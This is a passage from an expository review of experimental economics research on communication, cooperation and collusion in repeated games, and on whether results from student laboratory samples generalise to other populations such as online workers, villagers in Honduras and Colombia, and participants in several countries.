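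Players did renegotiate. After one player cheated, someone proposed High in 89 per cent of the second chats, and 64 per cent of the pairs who heard this proposal ended up at High. Victims of cheating chose High 65 per cent of the time when they could talk again, compared with 45 per cent when they could not. The second chat therefore made cheating more profitable, but people still cheated less when they had one.

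Cooper and Kühn think the reason is that victims could reproach the cheaters, much as players did in the commons games. Seventy-three per cent of victims did so, one with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." But the evidence that people cooperated to avoid such remarks is indirect. The 56 players who never received a reproach cheated on 2 per cent of their agreements, while the other 20 cheated on 49 per cent, and receiving a reproach did not make them cheat less. This comparison is partly circular, because players were reproached mostly for cheating. Those who were never reproached may have mostly kept their agreements because they feared reproach, or because they disliked breaking agreements.

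### Agreeing to take turns

An agreement must also be clear enough for both players to follow, which is harder when the best outcome is a pattern over several rounds. In the game with the freeway and the side road, pairs who did not talk discovered turn-taking largely by accident. In *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) tested whether talking removes this difficulty.

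The players were students at the University of Tasmania. Each played 30 rounds with one partner and knew when the game would end. In each round, a player could claim the larger prize or yield. If one claimed and the other yielded, they earned 30 points between them, so a pair that took turns averaged 15 points each per round. If both yielded, they earned nothing. In each version of the game, 16 pairs played in silence and 16 played with chat. The table shows how many pairs took turns and how many still did so in the last round.

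| If both claim | If one claims and the other yields | Silence: took turns | Silence: to the end | Chat: took turns | Chat: to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 each | 20 and 10 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 each | 20 and 10 | 11 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 11 each | 29 and 1 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 10 |

In the first version, taking turns is an equilibrium through the last round, because a player whose partner claims earns 10 points by yielding and nothing by claiming too. Chat led nearly all the pairs to take turns. In the other two versions, claiming always earns more in the current round, so two selfish players who know which round is last should both claim throughout. Yet with chat, all 32 pairs took turns, and 23 of them continued to the end. Talk therefore did more than help players find an equilibrium. Promises or a sense of belonging to a group may have kept them to the agreement, as in the public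 goods games.

Sibly and colleagues infer from this that some silent players wanted to stay ahead of their partner, and that chat made such people cooperative. But a silent player who always claimed might not have recognised the partner's attempts to alternate as a proposal. In nearly all the silent pairs that settled on both claiming, one partner had tried alternating early on, but this would be an obvious invitation only to someone who was already thinking of taking turns.

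Practice did not help silent players much. In a further experiment, students played the version with prizes of 29 and 1 with five partners, one after another, for 14 rounds each. In each of these five matchings, between 8 and 10 of the 16 silent pairs took turns, whereas all 16 pairs with chat did.

Pairs with chat sometimes broke the pattern. In the two versions that paid 11 points each when both claimed, there were 12 interruptions before the end, and nine benefited one of the players. The players usually said they had made a mistake. Some probably had, but their partners could not tell an honest mistake from an attempt to take an extra turn.

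### Explaining accidents

This problem is worse when intentions and results often differ. A worker may try hard and still produce poor work, and a firm may lose customers because demand has fallen rather than because a rival has secretly cut its price. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I’m just a soul whose intentions are good*, created this mismatch in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. There was a 7/8 chance of another round and a 1/8 chance that the computer would reverse a player's choice. Players saw their partner's final choice, but not the one the partner had intended.

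Under these rules, two players who both try to cooperate succeed in any one round with a probability of 7/8 × 7/8, or 77 per cent. If both play Grim, which never forgives a defection, they have about a 12 per cent chance of getting through eight rounds, the average length of a game, without an accident. Most pairs therefore need some way to recover from accidents.

In half of the sessions, each player had to send one of two messages with every choice, saying which action they had chosen. A partner might see a defection along with a message that the player had chosen to cooperate. That message could be an honest explanation of an accident or a false excuse for a deliberate defection.

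The messages raised cooperation in one version of the game and lowered it in the other. In the first, cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost. Simple strategies such as Grim could then support cooperation in equilibrium despite the accidents, though Always Defect was risk-dominant. The messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent. In the second, cooperating gave the partner only one and a half times its cost, so Grim could no longer support cooperation, and the messages lowered cooperation from 39 to 28 per cent.

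Players lied more often in the second version. If everyone had told the truth, players could have ignored accidents and punished only deliberate defections, and cooperation could have been an equilibrium there too. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people had less reason to believe the messages and became suspicious of one another. The experiment had three sessions of each kind, with 312 people in all, so the opposite effects need replication. But the pattern fits the view that talk works best when players already have a selfish reason to keep the agreement.

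Two fixed messages also leave little room for an apology or a plan for what to do next. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied free-form chat in a similar game. Some pairs could chat only before the first round, some before every round, and some not at all. Depending on the version, players saw either their partner's true action or only an unreliable signal of it. In one version with unreliable signals, players did not know what signal their partner had received about them, so someone who had tried to cooperate could provoke retaliation without knowing why.

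One chat before the first round produced very high cooperation at the start. Where players could see each other's true actions, cooperation stayed high, and further chats added little. Where they saw only unreliable signals of those actions, cooperation fell quickly if they had chatted only once. Dvorak and Fehrler reported in a 2018 version of the paper that cooperation was stable under those conditions only if players could talk before every round. Players used the later chats to share information and plan, and many truthfully told their partner what signal they had received. They also became slower to punish and quicker to forgive apparent defections.

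### Collusion after the talk stops

Once talk has made players confident in one another, they may be able to keep cooperating without it. In Potsdam, students chatted for a minute and then played in silence for about four rounds on average. Those who chatted cooperated in 97 per cent of first rounds and 92 per cent of all rounds in the milder version, and in 78 and 72 per cent in the harsher version. At Brown, where the agreement was not an equilibrium, contributions fell more noticeably within three rounds of a chat.

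Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann found that the effect also lasts in larger groups of competitors. In an experiment they reported in 2012, groups of firms set prices with and without the chance to talk. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and firms that had talked continued to collude successfully after they no longer could talk. Sibly and colleagues note that some groups in these experiments even took turns, though the game gave them no incentive to. Because collusion can outlast the talking, competition authorities may not bring prices down by breaking up a cartel's meetings. By contrast, silent groups of four in the quantity games failed to collude. Such groups may need talk mainly to find a plan and start following it together.

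A single conversation is most likely to be enough when players can see exactly what the others do and the agreement pays well enough that players keep it despite small doubts. In the harsher Potsdam game, where cooperating alone was costly, cooperation declined even though players chatted with each new partner. If accidents can look like defections, partners need to keep talking so that one bad result does not set off retaliation.

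## Do the findings hold beyond small student samples?

Most of the players in these experiments were student volunteers. The findings could hold for other people in three senses. Other people might reach the same level of cooperation, which is required to predict how much a village will give to repair its road. They might start higher or lower but move in the same direction over the rounds, which is enough to predict whether giving will fade. Or they might respond in the same way to a change in the rules, such as a chance to talk or to punish, which is what someone deciding whether to call a meeting needs to know.

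Average giving in public goods games has declined over repeated rounds in very different populations. The level of giving varies a good deal, and some rule changes that work in one place fail in another.

### Students and other adults

For *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, Belot, Duch and Miller (2015) recruited 63 students and 65 other local people to a new experimental laboratory in Oxford. They found the non-students through newspapers, shops, pubs and emails to university staff. Both groups played several games, including ten rounds of the standard four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each.

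| | Students | Non-students |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens given, round 1 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Average tokens given, round 10 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gave nothing, round 1 | 24% | 9% |
| Gave nothing, round 10 | 52% | 29% |

Giving roughly halved in both samples. The non-students gave slightly more at the start and at the end, but neither difference was statistically significant. A clearer difference was that a larger share of students gave nothing in round ten. The students who still gave averaged about 10 tokens, compared with about 7.6 for the non-students who gave, so the overall averages were similar.

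Some of the difference in free riding may come from ability. When Belot and colleagues controlled for scores on a short intelligence test, the first-round gap shrank by a third and was no longer statistically significant. The round-ten comparison also looks more certain than it is, because it treats 128 people as independent although they had influenced one another in 32 groups.

The two samples differed far more in games that people played only once. In a dictator game, where one player decides how much of £10 to give to another, students gave £1.60 on average and non-students gave £3.50. In a trust game, 35 per cent of students and 82 per cent of non-students sent their £10 to a partner, who received three times as much and could keep it all. The Oxford students were evidently less generous and less trusting than local non-students, but this made little difference to how average giving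 changed over ten rounds.

People who answer an advertisement in a pub have volunteered too, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of being a student from that of being someone who signs up. Exadaktylos (2013), in *Economic Experiments Outside the Lab*, reports an attempt to separate them. Pairs of interviewers visited homes throughout Granada, Spain, and had people play three games, including the dictator and trust games, for a one-in-ten chance of real payment. They then asked each person whether they would come to a laboratory to make similar decisions. Of the 765 people with complete answers, 170 were students, 350 were willing to come, and 90 were both.

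Those 90 participants resemble the usual subjects of laboratory experiments. After adjusting for age, sex, income, education and several other characteristics, Exadaktylos found only one difference between them and everyone else. They offered about 66 cents more when dividing €20 with a partner who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, and this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.092). In the dictator game, students as a whole gave about 6 per cent less of the money than other people.

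He concluded that these findings do not discredit the use of student volunteers. But the adjustments for age, income and education only show whether students behave like otherwise similar people, while the level of cooperation in a real town depends on its residents' actual ages and incomes. With only 90 student volunteers, the study could also have missed moderate differences, and its "non-volunteers" had at least agreed to a forty-minute interview. People played each game only once, so the study provides no evidence about how behavior changes over repeated rounds.

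Cappelen and Nygaard, with co-authors in Norway, found larger gaps when they compared students with a representative sample in dictator and trust games. The two groups differed fundamentally in how selfish they were and in which moral considerations they gave most weight. Men and women in the representative sample also had different moral motives, a difference that the students hardly showed.

In *Testing the Waters*, the broadest comparison, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same paid tasks to most of the undergraduates at one American university, a representative sample of Americans and workers on Mechanical Turk. They concluded that students' behaviour sets bounds on the behaviour of other populations. If students are at the selfish end of the range, for example, their generosity is a lower limit for everyone else's. Relationships between behaviours were similar across the samples, so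 a person's answer to one task predicted their answer to another about equally well in each. Snowberg told the American Economic Association that the choice of sample matters if a researcher needs an actual value, such as how heavily people discount the future.

### Playing online

Experimenters can recruit hundreds of people online in an afternoon, but have little idea what those people are doing while they play. To see whether this matters, researchers used identical instructions and screens to run a public goods game with 62 groups of four on Mechanical Turk and 18 groups in laboratories at Harvard and Yale. Fixed groups played ten rounds, then ten more in which players could pay to punish one another.

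In the first ten rounds, the online players gave more than the laboratory players, but their giving fell at a similar rate. Punishment raised contributions in both places, though people online used it less. The online players were not a cross-section of internet users, however. They came from the United States, and other employers had approved at least 90 per cent of their past work. About one in six of those who reached the comprehension questions failed them and could not play.

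Dropout is the main difficulty with online experiments. Closing a window is easier than walking out of a laboratory in front of everyone, and each departure disrupts the game for three other people. If people left because their partners gave little, the least cooperative groups would be the most likely to break up, which would bias the results by making average giving appear to fall too slowly. In this experiment, the researchers concluded that people most likely left for outside reasons, such as lost connections and distractions, and that being able to punish others did not affect how many left. Dropouts do not seem to have biased Mao and colleagues' four-week experiment either.

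Inattention can be just as damaging. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters’ Dilemma*, had people play four games once each, either in a laboratory or on one of two online platforms, Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In one game, the choice that paid the player most was also best for the group, so nobody who was paying attention had a reason to avoid it. Even in that game, noisy behaviour accounted for 60 per cent of the observations on Mechanical Turk and 19 per cent on Prolific.

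If noisy players choose between two options at random, a sample with 60 per cent noise would show 30 per cent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even if nobody wanted to cooperate. Noise also makes a treatment's effect look smaller. If talking raised cooperation by 50 percentage points among attentive players and had no effect on the rest, the average in the same sample would rise by only 20 points. A weak effect in an online experiment may therefore be due more to inattentive players than to a weak treatment, unless the experimenter first screened out people who did not understand the game.

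### The same rule in sixteen cities

The online experiment copied one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world, described in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. According to the chapter *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, these participants were also mostly undergraduates, so the 2008 experiment shows how much students differ between countries.

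The online summary *Anti-social Punishment* reports that, without punishment, contributions started high in some cities and low in others but fell over time in all of them, including Boston, Chengdu, Minsk and Muscat.

The effect of punishment differed between samples. A player could give up one point to take three from another member of the group. Keeping a token instead of contributing it gains a player 0.6 points, so losing three points for every five tokens kept cancels the gain. Punishment can make selfish people contribute, but only if it falls mainly on those who give little. If someone who gives everything loses as much to punishment as someone who gives nothing, giving all 20 tokens still leaves a player 12 points worse off than keeping them.

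In some cities, players punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment in Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Istanbul, Minsk, Muscat, Riyadh and Samara. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, where people may take punishment by strangers as an insult instead of a correction. But countries differ in many ways, and 16 groups of students are a small sample for deciding which difference is responsible.

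These results weaken a common defence of student experiments, which Belot and colleagues describe. Students may cooperate more or less than other people, the defence goes, but a treatment that raises cooperation among students should also raise it elsewhere, if not by the same amount. Someone who tested punishment only in Boston and expected it to raise cooperation everywhere would have been wrong about nearly half of the 16 cities, even though the subjects in all of them were similar in age and education.

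### 134 villages in Honduras

The largest of these tests outside a university used far more groups and far less privileged people. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) report public goods games with 2,591 people in 134 isolated villages in western Honduras. The players were 37 on average, 59 per cent were women, and a quarter had no schooling.

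In each village, the researchers randomly invited 40 adults and divided those who came into groups of five. Players knew that their partners were neighbours but not which ones, and they could not talk. Each received 12 lempiras per round and chose on a tablet how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and split equally. Each lempira contributed returned 0.4 to its contributor, as in the standard student game. If everyone gave everything, each earned 24 lempiras a round instead of 12. The stakes were high, since each player's endowments over ten rounds totalled 120 lempiras and a typical cash income was about 50 a day.

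Groups stayed together for ten rounds, without knowing how many there would be, and saw the group's result after each round. Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, which lowered efficiency from roughly 60 to 50 per cent. This decline of about one percentage point per round was slower than the 2.4 points in the 237 published games that Burton-Chellew and West collected. In the last round, 9 per cent of the villagers gave nothing, compared with 52 per cent of the Oxford students.

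Some of this may be because players didn't know which round was the last, so they couldn't plan to stop giving in it. Higher stakes are a less likely explanation, because earlier experiments that raised the stakes found no general increase in cooperation. It may also matter that the villagers were older than students and had to go on living beside the other players. These explanations can't be separated with this design.

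### Two paths or many steady people

Papamichalis and colleagues argue that players split into two groups, which the average does not show. After round three, the distribution of contributions had two peaks, one at 6 lempiras or below and the other above. The variance between players also rose by nearly a quarter over the session. The researchers fitted a model in which each player is in one of two hidden states in each round. The average contribution was 4.1 lempiras in the low state and 9.1 in the high state. A player in the high state had a 2.6 per cent chance of moving to the low state before the next round, while a player in the low state had only a 0.9 per cent chance of moving to the high one. At those rates, 79 per cent of players who began in the high state and 92 per cent of those who began in the low state would stay there through round ten.

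The raw choices show less permanence. The table counts a player as high in a round if they gave at least 6 lempiras.

| | High in round 10 | Low in round 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in round 1 | 1,055 | 472 | 1,527 |
| Low in round 1 | 195 | 869 | 1,064 |

About a quarter of the players finished on the opposite side from where they started. Some of these changes were trivial, since a player who gave 6 and later 5 counts as having changed sides. More than twice as many players moved down as up, which is why the average fell.

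The villagers' average contribution fell gradually from 7 to 6 lempiras, but it is possible that hardly any individual villager followed that pattern. The number of people giving all 12 lempiras stayed between 218 and 237 throughout, while the number giving nothing rose from 165 to 224. The same average decline could occur if everyone slowly gave less, or if most people held steady and a minority cut their contributions sharply. Only records of individual players can distinguish between these explanations. The villagers' records suggest that most held steady, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which everyone gradually learns the same lesson from experience.

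It is less clear that there are exactly two paths. The hidden-state model assumes two, so its results cannot rule out a single path. Papamichalis and colleagues also grouped players by their full ten-round histories and found that two clusters fitted better than three to six. But their measure cannot compare two clusters with one, and the separation was modest, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of the 1,826 people in the "high" cluster, 606 gave less than 6 lempiras in the last round. The two humps are more direct evidence, though a preference for round numbers such as 5 and 10 might produce a similar pattern.

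For one of the paper's main results, the researchers estimated how much players at each level of giving changed their giving in the next round. They found no change at 5.75 lempiras, which they call a tipping point. But villagers who gave less than this tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less. At a true tipping point, low givers would give even less and high givers even more. Lasting differences between people are still possible, because someone who usually gives 9 and happens to give 12 will probably give less in the next round. The pattern is what one would expect if people have steady habits and vary a little around them, and it isn't evidence that small early differences grow.

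### Where the critical mass comes from

Papamichalis and colleagues found that if about 60 per cent of a village's players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, the village had an even chance of ending with high contributions. The chance rose steeply above that share. They interpret the share as a critical mass beyond which cooperation sustains itself, and suggest persuading well-connected villagers to give early until the village passes it.

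The table of individual players offers a simpler explanation. Of those who started high, 69.1 per cent finished high, and of those who started low, 18.3 per cent did. If a share s of a village starts high and these rates apply to everyone, then

expected share finishing high = 0.691 × s + 0.183 × (1 − s)

The predicted final share of high contributors is one half when the starting share, s, is 0.62, which is within the researchers' margin of error of 0.55 to 0.64. (A village counts as "finishing high" if at least half of its players do.) A threshold near 60 per cent therefore appears even if players don't influence one another. Passing the threshold would not make cooperation grow under this formula, since a village that starts with 80 per cent high contributors should finish with about 59 per cent. One that starts with 40 per cent should finish with about 39.

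The village is also an odd unit for a critical mass, because each village had three or four groups of five and players saw only their own group's results. If high giving had spread from person to person, it should have done so within groups. The paper's estimates of this effect conflict. In one statistical model, what the other four players gave in the previous round had almost no effect on a player's next choice. In another, which used the others' giving two rounds earlier to isolate their influence, a player gave about one lempira more for every extra lempira the others had given on average.

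The second method is a reasonable attempt to separate influence from coincidence, but it assumes that giving two rounds ago affects a player only through giving in the last round. This assumption fails if people remember both rounds, or if a player's own generosity had earlier encouraged the others. Close matching also fits poorly with the theory the researchers use to explain the split, in which people dislike giving the same as everyone else. The experiment provides strong evidence that individuals differed persistently, but much weaker evidence that whole groups diverged.

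No one tested the proposal to start with well-connected people either. Villagers with more friends gave more, but each additional friend was associated with only 0.03 more lempiras per round. Men gave 0.57 lempiras more than women, and wealth made no clear difference. To find out whether early generosity spreads, an experimenter would have to assign it at random, for example by secretly asking one member of some groups to give everything in the first three rounds.

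If people mostly keep to their own level of contribution, a group's average depends heavily on who happens to be in it. In a study as small as the Japanese one, which had eleven groups, a few determined contributors or free riders can decide the result.

### Talking about a real commons

In rural Colombia, Juan Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis had villagers who depended on local forests play a commons game in groups of eight. After initial rounds in silence, some groups could talk before each decision, while others faced an official limit on how much each person should take, with a small chance of inspection and a fine.

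Cárdenas and his co-authors reported in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000) that the groups that talked moved toward the joint optimum and did better than those under the official limit. The limit helped at first, but the villagers' choices then became more selfish. The researchers suggest that outside enforcement led people to treat the forest as a private calculation instead of a shared responsibility.

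This agrees with Ostrom's student experiments, where talk also did more for earnings than fines alone. Finding the same effect among people who live from a commons is better evidence than another student experiment would be. But the villagers would see one another again after the game, so promises may have mattered more to them than to strangers at a university.

### Changing many features at once

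Two experiments can get different results because their players differ or because their games do. Most researchers change one feature of a game and keep the rest fixed, so they learn what that feature does in their version but not whether it does the same in others. For instance, announcing intentions helped players in one of Clark and colleagues' coordination games but not in another.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand, Duncan Watts and Abdullah Almaatouq (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including its length, whether players could talk, whether they could see one another's earnings and whether they could reward as well as punish. About 7,100 people played online under 360 combinations of these features, enough for the researchers to estimate how the effect of punishment depends on them.

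Punishment raised contributions fairly consistently, but its effect on earnings, after its costs, ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. Whether players could talk was the feature that best predicted a gain or a loss. Features also altered one another's effects. For example, longer games made punishment more useful, but how much more depended on whether players could talk.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether punishment works, perhaps partly because they were running different games. Punishment left average earnings about the same at Brown, but its effect varies very widely between games. The effects of talk, group size and the number of rounds could well vary in the same way, and researchers have mostly studied these factors a few at a time. However, the experiment varied games much more than it varied people, so it could not have shown that a rule that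 works in Boston fails in Athens.

### Repeating the experiments

It helps to know whether a result can be repeated with the same kind of people before asking whether it holds for others. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Colin Camerer and 17 co-authors repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, with samples large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven of the 18 gave a significant result in the same direction. The effects were on average about two-thirds of their original size.

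It is normal for effects to shrink somewhat in replications, because journals prefer significant results and a small study is most likely to get one when chance has exaggerated the effect. Any single striking effect in this literature is therefore probably smaller than reported. Friedman and Oprea's experiment on continuous play was one of those successfully replicated.

A well-known claim about cooperation held up less well. In 2012 Rand and two colleagues reported that people gave more to a common pool if they had to decide within ten seconds, and suggested that people are intuitively cooperative but become more selfish when they stop to think. When 21 laboratories repeated one of their experiments in 2017, time pressure made practically no difference overall. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under pressure did give more, but that comparison is unreliable because people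 who can decide quickly may differ from those who cannot.

The usual decline in contributions in public goods games is much better established than either, since hundreds of experiments by competing teams have found it. Comparisons between treatments within the game are less reliable, as the conflicting results for partners and strangers showed.

### The dispute over laboratory evidence

A result that replicates perfectly could still hold only in laboratories. In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued that experiments on generosity and cooperation give a misleading picture of behaviour elsewhere. Three of their reasons would make people look kinder in a laboratory than they are: subjects know that a researcher is watching and may behave better than usual; the stakes are small, so behaving well costs little; and those who volunteer may be unusually cooperative. The fourth reason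 is that the setting is artificial, and people bring to it habits from daily life that the experimenter cannot see.

Camerer replied that most experimenters want to know how incentives, information and rules affect behaviour in general, not to predict behaviour in one particular place. He argued that a laboratory is as legitimate a place to study this as a fish market. He added that where researchers had deliberately matched a laboratory task to a situation outside it, there was no replicated evidence that the laboratory results failed to generalise.

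Later evidence answers some of Levitt and List's points. Snowberg and Yariv ran additional experiments to look for effects of being observed and found none. They also found that people who take part in laboratory experiments differ from those who don't in only a few respects. In Granada, volunteers were 7 or 8 percentage points more likely than others to return a partner's trust, a difference that came mainly from non-students. Since the students in Oxford were more selfish than their neighbours, using students may offset some of the extra kindness that a laboratory produces, but combining two opposite errors is still a poor way to estimate the level of kindness.

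The effect of the artificial setting is harder to test, because a researcher has to find people who don't think of themselves as subjects. The thesis by Exadaktylos also describes an experiment on trains in northern Greece in 2008. Researchers approached passengers midway through a journey of about an hour, gave each proposer ten one-euro coins and asked how many they would pass to an unknown passenger. None of the passengers had signed up for an experiment. Their offers varied more widely than is usual in laboratories, so the laboratory setting may explain part of the regularity of student behaviour. But only 77 people made offers, about 70 per cent of those approached declined, and the comparison was with other researchers' laboratory results. Exadaktylos calls the evidence inconclusive.

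None of this directly concerns movement over rounds. The nearest outside evidence on that question is the study of borrowers in Sierra Leone, whose repayments declined over time. Some evidence also suggests that behaviour in a game is related to behaviour elsewhere. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi and two co-authors used an hour-long experimental game to measure how many members of forest user groups were conditional cooperators. Groups with more of them managed their forests better, and Papamichalis and colleagues note that members of these groups also took on the work of monitoring one another by patrolling the forest.
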